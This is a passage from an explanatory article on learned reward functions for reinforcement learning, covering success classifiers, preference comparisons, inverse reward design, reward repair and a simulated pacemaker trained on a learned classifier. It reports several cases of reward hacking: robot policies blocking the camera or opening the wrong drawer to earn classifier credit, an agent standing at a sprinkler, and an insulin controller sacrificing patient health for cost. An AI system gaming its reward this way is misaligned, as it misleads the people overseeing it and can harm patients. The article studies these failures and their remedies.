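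In the framework of Fu and colleagues, the sum of the logarithms is the log-probability that the event holds at every step. For the first robot, this probability is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.00146, and its logarithm is −6.53. Maximizing this sum suits requirements that must always hold, such as keeping a car from colliding or a heart from pausing. Fu and colleagues derived a second objective for events that should happen at least once, such as a mug reaching its coaster. They tested both objectives on a simulated running robot that had to reach a goal position. The average distance from the goal was almost the same, but the at-least-once objective brought the robot closer at its nearest point (0.97 versus 2.01).

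### How a policy finds the classifier's mistakes

Suppose none of the training photographs shows the gripper directly in front of the camera, and the classifier gives that view a success probability of 0.99. A robot that starts with the mug far away and then blocks the camera for four steps gets a total reward of −4.605 − 4 × 0.010 = −4.65. This is higher than the −6.53 for moving the mug, so training favours blocking the camera.

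A test on ordinary photographs would probably miss this error, because such a view would rarely appear in them. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for states with high scores, including states unlike anything in the classifier's training data. According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier can avoid the problem only if its failure examples cover the entire range of possible states. When they trained a real robot on three tasks using fixed classifiers, the robot failed every test.

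### Adding the policy's own states as failures

Fu and colleagues proposed a remedy called variational inverse control with events (VICE). The user supplies only examples of success. The policy then runs, and the classifier learns to tell the user's examples from the states the policy reached, all of which count as failures. The policy trains on the updated reward and runs again, and the states it reaches are added as new failures. If the policy starts blocking the camera, pictures of the blocked view enter the training data as failures and the score for that view falls.

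The method also counts the policy's real successes as failures, which looks like a mistake. Suppose the user supplies 100 pictures of a mug on a coaster, and the policy reaches 50 similar states and 50 with the camera blocked. A simple classifier would give the mug on the coaster 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67 and the blocked view 0 ÷ 50 = 0. Real success still scores higher. The full method also corrects for how likely the policy is to take each action:

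D(s, a) = p(s, a) ÷ (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

The algorithm trains the output D to separate the user's examples from the policy's behaviour. π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and p(s, a) is the learned success term that supplies the reward.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy. They also trained policies on the true outcome, with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five trials. The learned rewards used the every-step objective.

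| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a point 3 m away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot barely got closer to its goal. VICE beat training on the true outcome on two tasks, because its graded scores helped the policy find the goal. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as the hand-written distance formula, so a learned reward could replace a good formula there.

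VICE needs many success examples, and Singh and colleagues note that the original version also needs millions of practice steps, too many for most real robots. The examples must also cover every kind of success. Any correct outcome they omit can enter the training data only as a failure, like the blocked camera. A pacemaker trained this way could learn to avoid a safe rhythm that nobody thought to include.

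### Asking a person about selected states

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed by asking a person questions during training. At fixed intervals, their program asks whether the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question really is a success. A standard method, asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, worked less well. The errors that a policy exploits are failures with high scores, so the highest-scoring states are the best place to look for them.

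In the mug example, blocking the camera has the highest score, so the program soon requests a label for it, and the person answers "failure". If retraining lowers the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.02, the total for blocking the camera falls from −4.65 to −20.25.

Singh and colleagues also combined the questions with VICE. They added confirmed successes to the user's examples, while confirmed failures needed no extra step because VICE already counts them as failures. They also changed VICE to accept images without a record of the robot's actions and to learn from stored experience, which greatly reduced the practice it needed.

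They tested four versions on a real robot arm, using 80 success images for each task. The last four columns show success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Training time | VICE and questions | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
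| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Only the combination solved all three tasks. The shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest. A reward based on one picture of the goal would not have allowed this. Ten trials are few, though. A policy that fails in a quarter of trials would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. At 60 beats a minute, a pacemaker handles 86,400 beats a day, so one error in 1,000 beats would mean 86 errors a day.

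The person labelled less than half a percent of the robot's steps but had to be available throughout training. Singh and colleagues consider about 50 questions per run a burden, and each new task starts from scratch.

Their questions target failures that the classifier accepts, but rejecting real successes can also hurt training. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes robot policies trained with learned success models. One model rarely accepted a failure but rejected many successes, and the policy's success rate stayed at around 50%. Another model recognised most successes, and the policy improved at first. When training continued for 500 steps, a growing share of the attempts the model accepted were failures, and the policy's success rate collapsed. In a 200-step run with a similar model, the policy improved throughout.

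### Learning from comparisons

An expert may be unsure whether a glucose trace is acceptable but still know which of two traces is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. People could choose the better clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair.

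The reward function has to explain these choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. R(A) is the sum of the learned rewards over clip A, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), so it depends only on the difference between the total rewards R(A) and R(B). The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how likely each is to win.

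*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives the full loss. Each comparison adds the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the current reward function gives glucose trace A a total of −3 and trace B a total of −4. The model predicts that a clinician will prefer A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the clinician prefers A and 1.31 if the clinician prefers B, in which case training raises B's total relative to A's. A tie counts as half a choice for each, so training moves the two totals closer together.

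*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the full procedure as a cycle in which the policy produces clips, people compare them, an algorithm refits the reward, and the policy trains on the result. People therefore keep judging new behaviour as it appears. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same model and loss to autonomous vehicles, with people choosing the more ethical of two drives. Comparisons can also correct a hand-specified reward instead of replacing it.

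A clinician's comparison of two traces shows which is better but not whether either is safe, which is an important gap for a medical device. The clinician can prefer one even if both contain a dangerous low, and adding 100 to both reward totals changes none of the predictions. Learning from comparisons has also required a lot of data. Singh and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues used about 1,000 comparisons and tens of millions of steps, even in simulation. They add that comparing clips is often hard early in training, when all of them may be equally bad.

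### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning models the reward from expert demonstrations (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). An expert performs the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. Many functions may fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward that gives everything the same score fits any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour equally good. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) treats inverse reinforcement learning as classifying candidate rewards by whether they fit the demonstrations.

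Examples of success show only the result of a task, so they do not require an expert to demonstrate how to do it. Cardiologists, for example, can judge a pacing trace, but they do not time each pulse by hand. Demonstrations would probably have to come from an existing pacemaker, and a reward learned from them could copy that device's faults.

### What robots use now

Success classifiers for single tasks work well on real robots. *SERL* used them for routing a cable and for moving an object between bins, and the trained policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task. Many of the same researchers built a later system, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). For each task, they typically collect 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes, and add more if the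 classifier makes mistakes. The robot gets a positive reward when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.

In one study, robots trained with a reward learned from examples assembled furniture, inserted computer memory and flipped objects in a pan, with a 100% success rate on every task. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took six. Policies that only imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. The learned reward doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the robots also learned from demonstrations and from a person who took over when they went wrong.

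The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, but 95% accuracy still allows 60 errors on a test set with the same proportions, 200 successes and 1,000 failures. If all 60 were failures misclassified as successes, 23% of the states classified as successes would be failures.

In *π∗0.6*, a paper on a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A short written formula turned the label into rewards by subtracting 1 point for each step, nothing for a successful ending, and a large fixed penalty for a failed one. A second network learned to predict the remaining total reward, and the policy learned to favour actions that did better than predicted. On making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method, which also used human corrections, more than doubled successful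 completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The reward used the human labels directly, without a success classifier, but someone had to judge every attempt.

Other researchers are building a single reward model for many tasks. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. The model takes a video and a written instruction and estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. During training it also learned to predict which of two videos follows the instruction better. This let the researchers use failed attempts without scoring them, since a failure only had to rank below a success. They also created artificial failures by rewinding parts of successful videos and by pairing videos with the wrong instructions.

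With Robometer as the reward, a real robot's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward, a rival model, the success rate reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group, found a similar fault in Robometer. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, then tested the policies on a real robot. They compared Robometer with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. The table gives the results of 120 trials on the real robot for each policy or reward.

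| Training reward | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with repair | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer improved the success rate but nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures. Checking the success rate alone would have missed this, and checking the reward model's overall accuracy would not have helped much. In simulation, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, little better than chance, when the failure had opened the wrong drawer. The average was high because most failures barely moved anything and were easy to reject. Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer well above those failures, and training replaced some of them with wrong-drawer failures.

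The fix is to redraw each video with every object the instruction does not mention in its starting position, then score the attempt again. A robot that opens the wrong drawer therefore gets no credit for that movement. This needs no human labels, but it requires a way to redraw the scene, and it corrects only the credit for moving the wrong object.

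## A simulated pacemaker trained on a learned reward

In 2024 Komp and colleagues trained a dual-chamber pacemaker controller in simulation without writing a reward function for it. They trained a neural network on labelled traces to tell correct from incorrect pacing, then used its scores as the reward. None of the eight controllers they produced this way made a pacing error in testing. However, the labels came from an automaton that followed a written specification. The experiment therefore tested whether a controller can learn a known rule from examples, but not whether cardiologists could supply the examples.

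The paper calls the network a reward machine. Unlike the automata of that name, it has no states or transitions that a person can read, so "reward classifier" describes it better.

### Making 11,000 traces

Existing heart recordings were of little use. According to Komp, many databases hold electrocardiograms taken at the skin, whose waveforms differ from the signal a pacemaker's leads pick up inside the heart. Libraries of the internal signal exist, but they store raw waveforms, whereas pacing logic works on events that filters have already extracted.

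Komp and colleagues therefore connected a simulated heart to the dual-chamber automaton that Dole and colleagues had compiled from duration calculus, and recorded what both did. Each trace lasted 1,000 time steps. The heart had six settings:

| Simulated heart | Behaviour | Correct traces | Faulty traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Both chambers beat normally | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Periodic sinus arrest | The sinoatrial node sometimes stops, leaving long gaps between atrial beats | 1,000 | 1,000 |
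| Mobitz II block | Every third ventricular beat is missing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Premature contractions | The ventricle sometimes beats early | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stochastic | Natural beats come at random times | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Complete block | No signal passes from the atria to the ventricles, and the sinoatrial node is failing too | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 5,000 | 6,000 |

The researchers left out traces with complete heart block because the pacemaker triggers nearly every beat in that condition, so correct traces would have been almost identical. In every setting, the heart's natural rate drifted at random. A network that memorised one fixed gap between beats would fail on these traces, because the blanking and refractory periods change with the rate.

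A faulty trace contained errors at random places, where the pacemaker either omitted a pace that was due or delivered an extra one. For example, if the atrium beats at step 100, the AV interval is 15 steps, and no ventricular beat follows, the ventricular pace is due at step 115. Waiting at step 115 is then an omission, and pacing at step 108 is an extra pace.

Most of the extra paces are easy to recognise because they are placed at random. In the earlier simulation by Dole and colleagues, atrial beats came about 25 steps apart. With similar timing here, only about one extra pace in 25 would fall on the step just before a ventricular pace was due. A device with a slightly wrong timer would make that kind of small timing error on every cycle.

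### Judging the last action in a window

Komp and colleagues cut the traces into windows of 20, 30, 50 or 100 steps, because a label for a whole trace would not show which of its 1,000 steps was wrong. They trained the classifier to label the last action in each window as correct or incorrect, given the steps before it. The robot classifiers of Singh and colleagues classified single camera images, whereas this one can also use earlier beats, as long as they fall within the window.

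They compared two kinds of network. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running memory forward. A transformer, the design behind current language models, compares all the positions in the sequence with one another. The researchers scored both by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the classifier's detections that are right) and recall R (the share of real cases that it detects):

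F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

| Window | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 30 steps | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 50 steps | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The LSTM was better at every window length, and the transformer got worse as the window grew. The pacemaker's timers may partly explain why longer windows helped so little. In the simulation by Dole and colleagues, the atrium beat about 18 steps after the ventricle, and the standard pacemaker then waited 15 steps for a ventricular beat. If the new traces had similar timing, a 20-step window usually contained the event that started the current timer. Most of a 100-step window was then irrelevant to the last action, and the transformer had to learn to ignore it.

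Precision and recall were close to each other in every case. If correct and faulty windows were equally common, an F1 of 0.95 would mean about 10 wrong grades per 200 windows, and an F1 of 0.78 would mean about 44.

### The training loop

The controller learned by a policy gradient method. It holds a probability for each action in each situation, and training raises the probability of actions that earn high grades. Komp gives the procedure in outline:

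1. The simulation starts with the heart in its stochastic setting, which produces the widest variety of situations.
2. At each step the controller paces the atrium, paces the ventricle or waits. Some of its choices are random, so that it tries actions it does not yet favour. The program writes each action and each natural beat into a log.
3. When the log is as long as the classifier's window, the classifier grades the last action.
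4. The program stores the log with its grade. After a low grade, it resets the simulation to the starting state. Otherwise the simulation continues.
5. After 200 logs, the algorithm updates the controller, discards the logs and begins a new episode.

The classifier gave 10 million grades over 50,000 training episodes, which took 200 million time steps with 20-step logs and a billion with 100-step logs. No cardiologist could grade 10 million paces and waits, and Singh and colleagues considered even 50 or so questions a burden, so a learned classifier or a written rule has to do the grading.

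Each log contains 20 to 100 actions, and only the last is graded. Every kind of decision still gets graded eventually, because the heart beats at random times and the logs end at all points in the cardiac cycle.

A more serious difficulty is that in the classifier's training data, every action before the final, graded one was correct, so the classifier never learned what a pacemaker should do after a mistake. If a device has missed a ventricular pace, for instance, it might deliver the pace one step late or wait for the next cycle, and the training examples don't show which is right.

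The resets keep the controller close to the histories in the classifier's training data, because a mistake in one log does not carry over into the next. They do not correct a mistake in the middle of a log. A controller that errs on 1% of its steps has an 83% chance of completing the first 19 actions of a 20-step log without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing the first 99 actions of a 100-step log. An untrained controller choosing at random would almost never do either, so early in training the classifier must have graded many windows unlike any in its data.

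Training succeeded anyway, which counts in favour of the method. But the finished controllers made no errors in testing, so the tests contain no example of a controller recovering from one.

### Eight controllers, one state machine

Komp and colleagues trained one controller for each combination of network and window length. They then switched off learning, ran the controllers with the heart in each of its settings, and found no incorrect paces, even from controllers trained with a classifier whose F1 was 0.78. A classifier with many errors can still train a correct controller if the right action earns the higher grade on average.

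The length of the test is uncertain. The paper lists results for six heart settings, and their steps add up to 300,000, but the printed total is 350,000. The pace counts do match their printed totals. Komp's dissertation, which also describes the study, reports 2 million steps and equates them with about 56 days of continuous operation.

If 2 million steps lasted 56 days, each step would be 2.4 seconds long, far too slow for a pacemaker. With 25 steps to a one-second heartbeat, a step would be 40 milliseconds, and 2 million steps would last 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The dissertation's figure of 56 days seems to come from mistaking seconds for minutes, since 80,000 minutes is about 56 days. At 40 milliseconds each, 300,000 steps would last 3 hours and 20 minutes, long enough to reveal frequent errors but not rare ones.

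For the second check, Komp recorded every distinct transition that occurred while each trained controller ran and assembled them into a state machine that a person could read. All eight controllers gave the same machine, and he judged it correct by inspection.

Eight bits describe each state. From left to right, they record which interval applies (1 for VA, 0 for AV), a ventricular sense, an atrial sense, whether the interval is still running, and whether the atrial refractory, atrial blanking, ventricular refractory and ventricular blanking periods are active. If the heart is silent, one cycle looks like this:

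| State | What is active | Learned action |
|---|---|---|
| 10011111 | VA interval, both refractory periods, both blanking periods | Wait |
| 10011010 | VA interval, both refractory periods | Wait |
| 10011000 | VA interval, atrial refractory period | Wait |
| 10010000 | VA interval | Wait |
| 10000000 | Nothing: the VA interval has ended | Pace the atrium |
| 00011101 | AV interval, atrial refractory period, both blanking periods | Wait |
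| 00011000 | AV interval, atrial refractory period | Wait |
| 00000000 | Nothing: the AV interval has ended | Pace the ventricle |

The full machine has 20 states, including those in which a natural beat has just occurred. Two of the bits are enough to determine the action in every state. If the interval is still running, the controller waits. If it has ended, the controller paces the atrium after a VA interval and the ventricle after an AV interval.

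Komp defends two transitions that look wrong at first. In one, the controller paces the atrium just after the ventricle has beaten, and in the other it paces the ventricle just after the atrium has beaten. In both cases the interval has run out, and withholding the pulse would let the heart rate fall below the lower limit. A device could check for a natural beat just before pacing, but a beat could still fall between the check and the pulse.

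A cardiologist can read the state machine's 20 states and dispute any of them, which is an advantage over an unexplained neural network. However, the state machine covers only situations that came up during the runs. It also describes only the controller, so the classifier that trained the controller remains unreadable.

The agreement among the eight controllers is weaker evidence than it seems. Komp notes that each state has only one valid action. Controllers that made no errors could therefore hardly have differed, at least in the states they visited.

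The eight bits also made the controller's task much easier. The simulation runs the timers and reports when they end, so a controller that reads the bits doesn't need to learn how long any interval lasts. The learner in the single-chamber experiment of 2021 had to infer those lengths from its rewards. Although the dual-chamber controllers handled a more complicated device, their success cannot be credited to the learned reward alone, because they started with working timers and used a different learning algorithm.

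The classifier had the harder job. Its logs contained only actions and natural beats, so it had to learn the timing from the examples.

None of the bits records whether the upper rate interval is still running. A controller limited to these bits could respect the upper rate limit only if the "interval running" bit stayed on until the pace was allowed. The written timers would then be enforcing the limit, rather than the controller.

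### Labels from a written rule

Komp and colleagues used the automaton in place of the clinicians who would label traces in practice. The automaton produced the correct traces, a program added errors to make the faulty ones, and each trace was labeled according to how it was made. This substitution favored the method, because the automaton applied one rule consistently to 11 million time steps, and clinicians would likely be less consistent.

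With labels from this source, the study can show that a classifier recovers a rule somebody has already written. The main argument for learned rewards concerns rules that nobody has managed to write, or that engineers have written wrongly. In this experiment, somebody had already done the difficult translation from English into logic, and the learned reward depended on it.

Any fault in the automaton also became part of what counted as correct pacing. Komp had already found one: the refractory period did not restart after a premature ventricular beat. If the automaton still had this fault when it generated the traces, the fault could have appeared among the 1,000 "correct" traces with premature contractions, and the classifier would have learned to accept it. A controller with the same fault would then have passed any test that used the automaton as its standard.

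Komp describes a situation in which engineers would have labels from a machine. A company that wants to replace an old device may find that the device's documents omit late design changes or are in a format that no current software can open. The original expert may have left. The device is then the only reliable record of its requirements. Engineers could run the device under many conditions, record the traces, and train a classifier on them.

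The experiment is a fair test for this purpose because the goal is to recover an existing rule. The old device would supply only good traces, so the engineers would still have to make the faulty ones. Komp suggests that they could treat any behaviour absent from the good traces as an error. A rare but correct response that never occurred during recording would then count as an error, much as VICE can count a success as a failure if the user left out that kind of success.

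### Clean signals

Komp and colleagues assumed that the pacemaker's sensing circuits were properly set and reported every natural beat correctly. Real circuits have to extract those beats from a noisy signal. Most of the energy in the heart's signal lies between 1 and 80 hertz. Breathing produces signals just below that range and muscles produce signals above it, but power lines interfere within it, at 16, 50 or 60 hertz. The device registers a beat when the filtered signal exceeds a threshold. If a clinician sets the threshold too high, the device misses beats and paces when it shouldn't.

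A missed beat, like the one that led the woman's defibrillator to shock her, would mislead both the classifier and the controller, because they depend on the same sensed events.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with noise in the events that a reward machine reads. It states that, for any reward based on a trace, the recorded events must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. A log that omits a premature beat fails this condition, whether a formula or a neural network computes the reward. The paper's running example is a grid-shaped office where an agent carries out tasks such as fetching coffee, so its method would need more work before it could be applied to cardiac signals.

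A simulator can avoid the problem during training because it contains the heart's true beats as well as the sensed ones. Engineers could give the controller the noisy sensed beats and have the classifier grade its actions against the true beats. Komp and colleagues did not need to separate the two because their sensed and true beats were the same.

Komp also warns that a trained controller can choose wrongly in situations its training did not include. Noise would create many such situations, so his dissertation later adds a shield.

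### Later work

Two later papers look for an explicit reward machine instead of training a neural network as Komp and colleagues did. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers one from part of an expert's policy. Engineers face a similar problem with the old device, because they can observe its behaviour but don't have its rules. The paper also describes earlier methods for cases where the rewards are known, which search for a machine that agrees with all the recorded inputs and rewards. Pacing traces that label each action as correct or faulty are records of this kind.

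*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses even less information, learning from sequences of states without rewards or event labels. Its tests use grid worlds. If such methods worked on pacing traces, a cardiologist could read the learned reward and might notice a refractory period that fails to restart. A cardiologist has no comparable way to find that fault in the LSTM.

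*Strategies and Considerations for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Komp, Boggaram and colleagues, 2025) reviews how learning algorithms could adjust the settings of implanted heart devices for each patient. Komp and Ashutosh Trivedi, another of the pacemaker researchers, wrote it with two cardiologists. The review emphasises formal specifications and shields. Its discussion of rewards and testing uses Dole and colleagues' hand-written pacemaker reward and shield as an example, but not the learned classifier. It describes real-world use of reinforcement learning in these devices as still "in its infancy".

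The review also considers rewards for harder goals than correct timing, such as less fatigue, less breathlessness and fewer hospital stays. Lightheadedness, for example, could mean that the device paces the atrium too slowly, that the ventricles do not reach the desired rate, or that the heart rate drops suddenly at the upper limit. A device that learned to avoid lightheadedness might pace too fast and cause chest pain instead. The review concludes that designers would have to keep evaluating and refining such a reward.

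For some of these goals, nobody has a specification that could generate the labels. In one type of heart failure, the ventricles contract well but fill poorly. The review cites two trials of faster pacing for this condition. Patients in myPACE reported a better quality of life with faster pacing, but in RAPID-HF, faster pacing during exercise improved neither oxygen consumption nor the heart's output. One explanation is that some patients benefit from a faster rate and others from a slower one. An automaton cannot produce correct traces for a patient whose best rate is unknown, so the labels would have to come from the patient's symptoms and the clinician's judgement.

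## The case for combining written rules with learned parts

Cardiologists may not know the best pacing rate for a patient whose ventricles fill poorly, but they know the pacemaker must respect its upper rate limit. Supporters of a combined approach think engineers can usually write a reward that is mostly right, and that learning everything from labels discards that work. Because knowledge is uneven, they would use data to correct the written reward where it fails, but keep the limits that protect the patient outside the learned part so that an error in a learned score cannot loosen them.

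### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. A designer writes and tests a reward with certain situations in mind, and would probably have changed it if it had led to bad behaviour there. In other situations, it may be very weak evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a robot's designer expects only grass and dirt, so the reward leaves out lava and the robot drives straight through it.

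In this framework, a reward is a weighted sum of features. The designer writes weights w̃, while the true weights are w*. A policy trained on w̃ in the designer's test environment produces average feature totals φ̃. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is:

P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β w*·φ̃) ÷ Z(w*)

Z(w*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, given the reward the designer wrote.

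Suppose a pump's reward has two features, hours of high glucose and hours of low glucose per day. The engineer tests it on a simulated patient who never exercises and never has low glucose. A penalty of 1 per high hour trains a controller that leaves one high hour a day. A penalty on low hours alone gives the controller no reason to dose, and it leaves five. The engineer writes the penalty on high hours. With β = 1 and three goals that were equally likely beforehand, the inference gives:

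| What the engineer may want | Weights (high, low) | Chance of writing this reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid high glucose only | −1, 0 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Avoid both, with lows ten times worse | −1, −10 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Avoid low glucose only | 0, −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The 0.98 comes from e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵). The tests contained no low glucose, so they provide no evidence about whether the engineer would penalise it.

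A patient who exercises now uses the pump. A large dose would lead to one high hour and one low hour, and a smaller dose to three high hours and no lows. Under the written reward these score −1 and −3, so the large dose scores higher. The method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead picks the plan with the best worst case across the plausible goals. The large dose could score as low as −11 and the smaller one no lower than −3, so the pump gives the smaller dose. Planning for the average goal would ignore the uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with one fixed reward.

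Calculating the sum Z takes a lot of computation because it needs a trained policy for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling some of those rewards or by treating the behaviour that w̃ produces as β expert demonstrations and running inverse reinforcement learning on them.

The method was tested on grid maps where 5% of the cells were lava, after training on maps with none. It reliably kept the robot off the lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw numbers for each cell, with no lava indicator. The method still helped, but it did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier had no category for lava and could mistake it for a target.

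Worst-case planning avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. In an insulin pump, a policy that always gave the cautious dose after an unfamiliar meal would leave glucose high. One remedy is to ask the designer more questions, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does by having the designer compare reward functions. Neither this version nor the original can put a weight on something its features do not capture, so if the features leave out low glucose, the inferred reward will too.

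### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works in the designer's own tests. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* drops this assumption. In one of its tests, the written reward for an insulin controller mainly counts the cost of insulin and hospital visits, and a policy trained on it saves money at the expense of the patient's health. The method, preference-based reward repair, keeps this reward and adds a learned correction g to each step:

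repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction is a neural network that starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It runs this policy and a reference policy, such as an older controller or one based on simple rules.
3. People compare traces from the new policy with traces from the reference policy and choose the better one in each pair.
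4. The algorithm refits g to all the comparisons so far.

The loss for g has three parts. The total correction over trace A is g(A). A pair is "agreed" if the original written reward ranks it as the person did, and "disputed" otherwise.

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over agreed pairs + λ₂ × average of g(preferred trace)² over disputed pairs

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the repaired reward. The λ₁ term discourages changes where the written reward already gives the right ranking. The λ₂ term affects how training corrects a ranking that the clinician disagrees with. Suppose the written reward totals −3 for glucose trace A and −1 for trace B, but a clinician prefers A because B contains a dangerous low. Under the model, that choice has a probability of only 0.12, so the preference loss is 2.13. Raising A's total by 4 or lowering B's by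 4 would bring the probability to 0.88 and the preference loss to 0.13. But if this is the only pair where the clinician and the written reward disagree, raising A adds 16λ₂ to the total loss and lowering B adds nothing, so training lowers B.

The correction favors lowering scores because, in most known cases of reward hacking, the written reward gives too much credit for something. Both λ weights shrink as agreed pairs accumulate, so the correction can still raise a score that is too low.

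A small test world shows why the method needs both the λ terms and the reference policy. An agent has to water tomato plants, but the written reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes the plants look watered. Without the λ terms, the correction raised the score of the few plants that the reference policy watered, and the new policy copied the reference and ignored the other plants. A rival method compared the policy only with itself. The agent headed for the sprinkler in every trace, so the comparisons contained no information about plants elsewhere.

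The larger tests were simulations of insulin dosing, pandemic rules and motorway traffic:

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the reference policy imitates | Comparisons per round | Result after two rounds, against learning a reward from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Puts cost before health | A few runs of a conventional controller | 1,521 | Better |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Governments' real measures | 6,241 | Better |
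| Traffic | Counts average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | A standard model of human driving | 361 | About equal |

Two rounds therefore took 3,042 comparisons for insulin, 12,482 for the pandemic and 722 for traffic. The competing method learned its reward from scratch with the same number of comparisons, and could also use the reference policy's traces. Over nine repeated runs, reward repair had a statistically significant lead over every rival at some stage in the insulin and pandemic tasks, but not in the traffic task.

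Learning from scratch was also less stable. In the tomato world, after 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch favored being on a plant, while the true reward counts only the first visit, so the policy stayed on one plant. The written reward already contained the information that this learned reward got wrong.

When a new policy trained on the repaired insulin reward for much longer than the policies used during the repair, the simulated patient's health eventually got worse. The paper recommends stopping after the same number of steps as those earlier policies. An engineer can follow that advice, but the result means that the repair removed only the errors those policies had exposed.

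Once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy, provided that the comparisons contain no mistakes and cover every trace either policy can produce. It may still fall short of the best policy. If the new controller already beats the reference and the written reward also ranks it higher, the comparisons lead to no further changes, even if a third way of dosing would be better.

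A new device may have no reference policy, but in the simulations an untrained policy that acted at random worked almost as well as a sensible one. The reference only has to visit situations that the new policy does not. Nobody could run a random insulin policy on a patient, though, so a team without a good simulator would need an existing controller. The written reward is harder to replace. When the researchers started from a random reward in the tomato world, the repair did not reach near-optimal performance, and they suggest learning from scratch in such cases.

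### Comparing imagined outcomes

Reward repair has to train a policy and collect new traces in every round. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) presents EARS, a method meant to avoid collecting traces by learning a reward before any controller has run. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had earlier worked on reward repair.

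EARS begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They list what people might care about, drop whatever they cannot measure with the available data, and write each remaining item as a feature, in the form of a short Python function. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. The models also guess a likely range for each feature.

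A program then draws imaginary outcomes at random from those ranges and asks for comparisons between them. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. Each answer narrows the possible weights. Say that a low hour costs a and a high hour costs b:

- Someone prefers a week with 20 high hours to a week with 10 high hours and 2 low ones. Then 20b < 10b + 2a, so a > 5b.
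- The same person prefers 10 high hours and 1 low hour to 30 high hours. Then a + 10b < 30b, so a < 20b.

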